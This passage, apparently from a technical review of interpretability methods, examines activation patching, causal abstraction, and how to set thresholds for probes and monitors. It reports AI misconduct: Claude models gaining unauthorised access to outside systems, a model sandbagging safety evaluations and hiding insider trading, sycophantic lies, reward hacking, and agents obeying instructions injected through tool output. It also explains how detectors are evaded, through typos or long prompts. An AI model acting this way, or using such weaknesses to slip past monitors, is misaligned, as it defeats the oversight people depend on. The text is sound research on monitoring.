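The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But h₃, which stores the input, hasn't changed, so the patch only seems to show where the network stores it. The patch wrote half of the difference in h₁ between the two runs into h₂, whose weight of 2 gave it the full effect on the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

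Large models have plenty of room for this. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small computes an activation of 3,072 numbers and then reduces it to 768, so at least three-quarters of the activation's dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, both in an MLP layer that contributes little to the IOI circuit and in the model's main stream of activations. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what remained.

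| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name above the right one on average. Without the disconnected part, the direction in the main stream kept most of its effect, as a direction the model really uses should, but the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

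Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information. They argue that even h₃ in the three-number example would fail the check. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, because the effects of changing h₂ by −1 and h₃ by 2 cancel out. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

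That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction v, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. So we can't use the three-number network to tell whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the axes used to describe the activations would swap the roles of the two directions.

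The argument about GPT-2 is more substantial. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of the answers, whereas Wu and colleagues have seen about 85% in other work, so they think DAS failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually share a signal, and three shifts of this size together would switch the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can make a small effect look large. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same.

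The comparison with the whole MLP activation still supports Makelov and colleagues' view of this direction. If the layer passed on the position signal in ordinary runs, replacing its entire activation should have transferred that signal, unless the layer held two copies that normally cancel. They accept that this is possible but think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. They found similar dormant pathways in the recall of facts, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

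Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found by training can overfit just as a probe can, so it too needs separate test data.

### Explanations that fit any network

Many circuit explanations include an algorithm, such as "work out which name came first, then output the one that isn't repeated". Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another. If the match is right, the network's new output should be the same as the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

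An alignment map is the function that translates activations into variables. DAS normally uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the map is unrestricted.

The result depends heavily on two of these assumptions. Each input must produce a different activation at every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The map can then behave like a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs involved in a swap from their activations, look up the algorithm's answer, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network's output then matches the algorithm's perfectly, but only because the map has carried out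 the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues found that maps like this can be learned in practice. They trained flexible maps to match an IOI algorithm to Pythia language models of several sizes. On held-out examples, interchange accuracy was 100% for models that still had random weights and could not do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, their most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. But linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

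These tests combined interventions with fresh examples, so passing such a test does not rule out a false explanation. However, for one algorithm in a simpler task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible ones were too small. Sutter and colleagues describe the solution in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

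Allowing only linear maps is an incomplete fix, because linear maps can also mislead. In favor of this restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, the most restricted maps the paper discusses, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights is a useful control, similar to the one Heap and colleagues used for feature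 labels.

More than one explanation can be right even when the map is simple. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x − x + x. The network copies its input, but we can describe how it does so in two ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't necessarily settle which part of the network represents which variable.

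### Statistical tests and stated distributions

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to make circuit scores more rigorous by developing statistical tests for three requirements: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is concentrated in the circuit, and that no part of the circuit is redundant. They tested six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model by hand met the requirements well, which is some evidence that the tests measure the right thing. Circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

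Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts from a more basic problem, which is that papers often report a score without defining the population it describes. The method requires a researcher to state two distributions, one for the inputs X and one for the interventions I. The quantity to estimate is then

θ = the average of Y(X, I) over both distributions

where Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1.

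The method also lets researchers look at their results as they go. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. If she checks after every hundred tests and stops as soon as the result looks good, her chance of a false claim is higher than 5%. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so she can stop whenever she likes. She can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if she reweights the results. For example, if she tests one kind of intervention five times as often as the stated distribution specifies, she gives each of those results a fifth of the weight.

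Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads, copying the heads' activations from a normal prompt into a run on an altered one. On average, the circuits recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the normal behaviour. For the 13-head circuit, 357 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 95% with confidence intervals that narrow when the results vary little, but 2,000 tests were not enough with simpler intervals.

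Two features of the score make these circuits look better than they might on Wang and colleagues' harder test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Restoring a head's activation also restores whatever earlier heads contributed to it. Restoring three name movers alone recovered 96.4%, but their normal activations already contain the chosen name, so this doesn't mean three heads can do the task.

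An experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits shows why a claim of fidelity has to specify the distribution of interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the activations of randomly chosen remaining units between images. The smaller network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A report of "99% fidelity" would therefore be misleading without the 10% swap rate. Asiaee notes that the method only gives a reliable estimate of a chosen score, which does not establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

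### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu address that last problem in *Position*, a May 2026 position paper arguing that "validation is not identification". In econometrics, a causal claim is identified if the data and a set of stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 1. This measurement needs little interpretation. Concluding that the model normally does the task through this head also requires assuming that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. Claiming that a circuit containing the head is the whole mechanism requires assuming that no other pathway is missing.

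Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list such assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if they were false. They audited ten well-known papers to show the need for this. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the claim, and three did so in part. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, clearly separated them, and both were critiques of existing methods.

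In a second audit, two people independently coded each of 30 papers. Again, none had a section on identification assumptions. 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

The audits are weaker evidence than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Agreement between the coders was also low, at 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

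They also criticize the IOI paper too harshly. They say its circuit has 10 heads, when it has 26, and complain that Wang and colleagues did not state that the circuit includes every causal pathway. Wang and colleagues had tested for missing pathways and reported that the circuit failed the most demanding version of the test. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found came from patching single directions, whereas Wang and colleagues patched whole heads. Makelov and colleagues even relied on the IOI circuit to decide where a real signal should be.

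The main argument doesn't depend on the audits, though. With the name movers' backups, the misleading MLP direction and the maps that fit random networks, an intervention gave a clear result, but the natural causal interpretation was wrong or incomplete.

Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering, so its results only need to work. They reply that their proposal applies only to papers that use causal language. Their reply seems right for narrow claims. A company that reports "ablating this direction cut refusals by 40% on these 1,000 prompts" has measured what it claims, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. But the company probably wants the effect to hold on future prompts too. To expect that, it needs either tests on similar prompts or a reason to think the same mechanism will operate there, and such a reason is a causal claim with its own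 assumptions.

### What an intervention establishes, and for which inputs

Like amnesic probing, a circuit ablation can show that changing an activation in a particular way changes the model's behaviour on the same prompt, which held-out accuracy cannot show. It doesn't show that the model produces the behaviour in that way without the intervention. The evidence for that is stronger if patching the whole component has the same effect as patching one direction in it, if the result holds under a different ablation method, and if the same procedure fails on a random network.

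All of this applies to the prompts the researchers used. Wang and colleagues built theirs from 15 sentence templates, and in every one the recipient's name occurred only once before the blank. According to their explanation, the model discounts a repeated name, so it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, the recipient, in the middle, such as one saying she had a good day. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

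This is better evidence for the explanation than another high score on the original templates, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure on a new kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the heads that normally steer attention away from "John" now also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour their analysis had not covered. The faithfulness of 87% therefore doesn't carry over to the new sentences. Researchers would have to repeat the ablations on those sentences to find out how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains there.

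## From a score to a decision: thresholds, rare events and the cost of errors

A company that runs a detector must decide what to do about each input, so it picks one threshold and accepts the errors that come with it. AUROC instead averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is useless in practice. Suppose a detector catches nothing until the threshold is low enough to flag 5% of harmless inputs, and catches everything from then on. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it is worthless to a company that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of its users.

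### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose 100 transcripts in a million contain the behaviour a company is looking for, and its detector has a true positive rate of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 97 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 transcripts, which is 9,999 false alarms. In general, if b is the base rate, the share of inputs that are real cases,

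share of alarms that are real = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to the same detector at three base rates.

| Real cases per million | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 487,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,740 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 9,999 | 1% |

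A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples matches the first row, and a rare kind of misuse might match the last. For half of the alarms in the last row to be real, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

It can also add a second stage of review. Suppose a reviewer, human or AI, confirms 90% of the real cases among the alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 88 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms are real, but the system now misses 12 real cases instead of 3. This calculation assumes that the reviewer finds the false alarms no harder to judge than ordinary transcripts. If they resemble real cases so closely that the reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of the confirmed alarms are real.

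Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for much rarer events, cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe. A probe could fill the role of the first scan, which wasn't an interpretability tool. The second stage can't recover a case that the first doesn't pass on, and an earlier, narrower search had left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

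Kramár and colleagues tried a two-stage arrangement for Gemini that uses less compute. The probe clears prompts that score below a low threshold, flags those above a high one and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. Since the prompts above the high threshold get no second check, that threshold has to be strict enough to limit false alarms by itself when the base rate is low.

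### What a few typing errors do to a probe

The rates of 97.4% and 1% come from a real probe. In *Latent Undertow*, researchers at the company Zenity trained the probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message. They then made about three small edits to each test message. These included a typo from a neighbouring key in the last word, a similar typo earlier in the message, a misplaced capital letter, and a full stop in place of the final question mark.

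| | Clean messages | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

Editing the messages raised the share of malicious prompts missed at a 1% false positive rate from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUROC barely changed because it averages over all false positive rates, so a 12-point loss confined to the lowest 1% of that range would lower it by only 0.0012. The extra misses occurred because the edits lowered some malicious prompts' scores into the range of the highest-scoring harmless ones. An outdated threshold was not the cause, since the researchers had reset it to keep the false positive rate at 1% on the edited messages.

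A typo mainly affects the activations close to it. It turned the activation at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, without changing its length much. The activations at the end of two different prompts were only about 35 degrees apart. The typo's effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to typos near the end of the message. A more complex probe at the same position lost 12.5 points, so the weakness came from where the probe read rather than how it classified. Probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a point.

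Errors throughout the message hurt performance more. When the researchers put a typo in every second word, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points and two of the whole-message designs lost about 4 points each. A third whole-message design, which gave every token equal weight, lost 16.8 points.

The best fix for the last-token probe was to move the reading point. The researchers added about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of them, then discarded them. The true positive rate was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with typos. Training the original probe on messages with typos reached only 93.8%.

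The combined edits were a stress test, and the researchers do not claim that they match what real users type. They also tested the probes on only one model. But the edits mostly preserved the messages' meaning. A Claude model judged that the models had understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of cases, including those with a typo in every second word.

New datasets hurt the probe's performance far more than typos did. The researchers also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests, again resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the average true positive rate was 38.9% without any typos. The extra tokens raised it to 47.2%. A builder who had seen the extra tokens work in ordinary held-out tests might have thought the probe was ready for use.

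### Thresholds that don't transfer

In those experiments, the researchers could reset the threshold because they had labelled examples from the new dataset. A company that ships a fixed threshold may get a very different false positive rate from the one it planned. When the researchers left the threshold at 0.5, the last-token probe flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts in one unfamiliar dataset of instructions, but 99.6% of those in a dataset of conversations about using software tools.

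In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, a linear probe flagged between 12% and 26% of harmless messages in two collections of real chatbot traffic, depending on the model and the collection.

Setting the threshold on real traffic instead brought the false positive rate close to 5%, but the probe's average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, the detection rate was only 19–42%, although the average AUROC was 0.88–0.95.

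A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks of one kind a detector catches. Another detector in the study compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. These attacks differ mainly in a string of characters at the end, so their scores lie close together and a threshold can miss nearly all of them. Averaging over all attacks would make this difference look modest.

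Other recent studies have found similar failures. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that thresholds set for 5% false positives on one collection of harmless prompts gave 27% to 31% on another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a probe's direction worked nearly as well across subject areas as within them. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one area typically gave about 7% in another, and 26% to 31% in the worst cases.

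Choosing a new threshold does not always correct a probe's errors. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on data from their training source. The study then tested them on 70 harmless prompts, each matched with a harmful one. At the original threshold, each probe let through between one and 22 of the 70 harmless prompts. Choosing a new threshold on matched prompts still left an error of 23% to 33%, so the probes were also ranking these prompts badly.

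Many probes give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 are real cases. Calibration can fail on new data as easily as a threshold can. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the average gap between the score and the actual frequency rose from 0.023 within a subject area to 0.156 across areas.

A change in the base rate breaks calibration even if the inputs are otherwise the same. Suppose a builder calibrated a probe on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, and a new answer scores 0.99. At that base rate, the odds are 99 to 1 that the answer is deceptive. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive when the probe is in use, we divide those odds by 9,999, which leaves a probability of about 1%.

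### Deception probes at a 1% false positive rate

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the researcher counts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They had trained the probes on much simpler material, such as true statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

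This result is impressive, and it is better evidence than a held-out score would be because the test data were unlike the training data, though the doubts about deception labels apply here too. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that performance was still "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The probes scored unrelated chat much lower than honest answers in the deception scenarios, which suggests that they partly detected text about deception. A company whose model often discusses fraud or secrecy could therefore have a false alarm rate far above 1%. Some honest responses also got high scores for no obvious reason, and the probes did only about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcripts.

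Even if the 1% false positive rate held everywhere, the base rate would limit how a company could use the probe. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends a transcript to another model for review, but not if it shuts down a customer's agent.

### Weighing one error against another

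The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a probe's score is a calibrated probability p, a company should flag an input when the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag everything with a probability above about 0.1%. A detector whose alarms are 99% false can then be well worth running. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and the same alarms aren't worth acting on without further review.

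Kramár and colleagues made this choice for Gemini by setting each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on different kinds of validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about computer security 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

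These weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that counts as much as one missed attack depends on the base rate. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless prompts, and ten percentage points of misses is ten attacks. One missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If 1,000 prompts in a million are attacks, it counts as much as about 100.

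A single weighted score can also make a bad failure look small. The attention probe that missed 88% of attacks in long prompts had a weighted test error of 3.5%. Another design missed only 0.4% of those attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and its weighted error was 5.4%. The first probe is better if the weights are right and attackers don't learn that they can usually evade it by writing long prompts.

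### How many cases a claim needs

To claim a low miss rate, a researcher needs many positive examples. If a detector's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all n independent positive examples in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses, which is roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1% for 300 examples and about 10% for 30. A single miss among 300 raises it to about 1.6%. As with any held-out score, these limits assume independent examples and apply only to the source of those examples.

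The same arithmetic applies to setting a threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) asks how many independent harmless cases a builder needs to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms within a chosen limit. Even the strictest choice, setting the threshold at the highest score among the harmless cases, requires at least 59 cases for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%. A builder needs about 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%, the rate that would have made half of the alarms real in the earlier example. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

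Someone also has to decide whether a case is a single check or a whole task, because the two have different false-alarm rates. A monitor may check an agent dozens of times during one task. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 checks and 64% for 20. In practice, results from the same task tend to be correlated, so the true figure is usually lower, but a builder can't calculate it from the single-check rate alone.

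Gao tested monitors on an agent that encountered malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. Other monitors' thresholds were too lenient and produced false alarm rates of 19% to 20% when set for 10%.

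Gao had decided in advance that the test needed 40 positive cases. It had fewer, so Gao treats the result as inconclusive. Gao also does not conclude that activation monitors are ineffective. In a test on high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

Once a detector is running, reviewers normally look only at what it flags. They can then measure how many alarms are real, but not how many real cases the detector missed. If they confirm 97 real cases among 10,000 alarms, the total number of real cases could be 100 or 1,000. To estimate the total, they also have to review a random sample of the inputs that the detector didn't flag.

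Estimating how many rare events were missed takes a lot of checking. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts and find no real cases. The rate of real cases among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 0.3%, or almost 3,000 misses. To bring that limit down to 30 misses, they would have to check about 100,000 transcripts and still find none.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose conversations were monitored by a language model, not an interpretability tool. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The monitor had flagged all six, a true positive rate of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs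 from 54% to 100%.

Reviewers can find more misses in the same time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. Stamatis and colleagues also followed up 318 conversations that the monitor had flagged in only one or two of four runs, too few to count as an alarm under the rule they later adopted. They found none in which the chatbot had failed to offer crisis help. But a detector can also give a real case a very low score, so some of the sample has to come from the lowest scores. Planting known cases in the traffic takes less work, but it only measures how well the detector catches the kinds of case that someone thought to plant.

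### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

In September 2026 Goodfire announced probes that detect reward hacking. It says the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these claims.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three common agent benchmarks, which is an unusually favourable base rate. At 50%, a probe with the error rates in the first example would be right in 99% of its alarms. But the base rate depends on Goodfire's broad definition of reward hacking, whose examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. If a company only wanted to catch agents stealing an answer key, the base rate would be lower and more of its alarms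 would be false.

Goodfire proposes using probes to find broken training environments that encourage cheating, which doesn't require a very accurate probe. Suppose a probe flags 95% of hacks and 10% of honest runs. It would flag 78% of runs in an environment where 80% are hacks, and 14% where 5% are. The difference is obvious over a few hundred runs, even though only a third of the alarms in the second environment are real. Another proposed use, pausing a run to stop a hack in progress, needs a much more accurate probe because it depends on single alarms. Using the probes to catch a rare attack like the July break-in at Hugging Face would be harder still.

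Frequent hacking also makes the false positive rate harder to measure. If 96% of 1,000 runs are hacks, only 40 are honest, and a probe that flags none of those 40 could still have a false positive rate of about 7%. A buyer who plans to monitor mostly honest agents would need to test the probe on many more honest runs.

A probe can catch hacks that a language-model monitor misses simply by flagging more runs. A fair comparison therefore sets both to the same false positive rate and also counts the hacks that only the language model catches. Reviewers should also check some runs that neither monitor flagged, because hacks that both miss would otherwise be counted as honest work.

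## Which tests have predicted reliability

A company choosing a monitor rarely has many real cases to try it on, so it has to rely on some other test. The test's predictive validity is how well a tool's score on it predicts the tool's performance in later use. The same test can predict performance well for one use and badly for another.

### How to measure predictive validity

Researchers could measure the predictive validity of tests for deception probes as follows:

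1. Choose a set of final cases that resemble real use, and hide them from everyone who builds or selects probes.
2. Collect many probes, built in different ways.
3. Score every probe on each candidate test, such as held-out accuracy, datasets left out of training, counterfactual pairs and ablation.
4. Run every probe on the hidden cases.
5. Calculate how strongly the scores on each test correlate with the final results.

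The study would need many probes as well as many examples. If 20 probes showed a correlation of 0.5 between a test and the final results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 probes, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63.

Studies like this seem to be rare, so the available evidence comes from studies that carry out part of the design. The Aletheia's Quest contest followed most of it, but its hidden results were not yet public when EleutherAI described the contest. The Gemini researchers' comparison of random seeds covered only one selection score. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers seldom check an interpretation by predicting a model's outputs on new inputs.

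### Scores for sparse autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether three scores from SAEBench, a widely used test suite, rank sparse autoencoders correctly. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations, each a sum of a few of 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, ranked them by how closely their features matched the known directions, and checked whether the SAEBench scores gave the same ranking.

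The first score, sparse probing, is the held-out accuracy of a probe that can use only a few of the autoencoder's features. For the second, spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a probe on data with a confound, ablates the features most associated with the confound, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. For the third, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher ablates the features that matter most to one probe and checks that other probes are affected less. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the true quality of the match. Each setting is the number of features the probe uses (1, 4 or 16) or the researcher ablates (10, 100 or 500).

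| Score | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Held-out accuracy was the best guide here, and the two scores based on ablation were unreliable. One of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect autoencoder built from the known directions below 11 of the 35 trained ones at its usual setting of ten features. A score therefore isn't trustworthy just because it uses an intervention such as ablation.

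Held-out accuracy still showed a ceiling effect. Probes that could use 16 features to detect a single known feature scored above 0.99 for nearly every autoencoder, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test label scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

Chanin also trained four variants of one autoencoder design on a real language model, three times each with different random seeds. On many of the scores, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once could easily have chosen one that scored best by chance.

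A good match with known directions also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder is useful in practice. Chanin summarises three comparisons from 2025 that tested usefulness more directly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression when training data were scarce, labels were noisy or the inputs shifted. In AxBench, steering with autoencoder features worked less well than prompting or using a difference of averages. Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task. Chanin concludes that the standard scores overstate how well autoencoders do in practice.

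Standard scores can also rank the same tools differently. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features in nested groups, were far better than others at separating concepts but slightly worse at reconstructing activations. A researcher who chose by reconstruction would have picked a different autoencoder.

These comparisons are a fair test of how useful a tool is to someone who already knows which concept to detect or steer. They are weaker evidence of how well it finds concepts that nobody has thought of, which is the main reason to learn a large dictionary of features. Auditing tests come closer to that use.

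### Truth probes in new domains

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested them on many other kinds of data. They used five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, while a statement about what Frodo carried to Mordor is true only in fiction. They also made two datasets about lying.

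For sycophantic lies, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a control with the same question and biography in which the model kept its original answer.

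In the other dataset, "expectation-inverted", the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

All the probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from their own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also did well on the other four, but their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

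Neither held-out accuracy nor the first round of shifted tests predicted this failure. A builder could have tested a probe on four unfamiliar types of truth, seen good results each time, and still deployed a detector that missed sycophancy.

The labels are open to dispute, though. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would misclassify every expectation-inverted example under these labels, so a low score there may not be a fault in the probe. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the model gave a different answer to a neutral prompt. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and in some cases it may have changed which answer the model represented as correct.

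Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. In each domain, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. The model's activations must therefore contain directions that work across domains, even though probes trained on one domain usually missed them. The researchers found several by repeatedly training a probe on all the domains and projecting out its direction. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the domain. After they removed these general directions, new probes trained on one domain still detected truth there but were close to chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models have a single one.

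This recovery is of limited use to a builder. The combined probe's training data included sycophantic lies, so its good score on new ones is another held-out score. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

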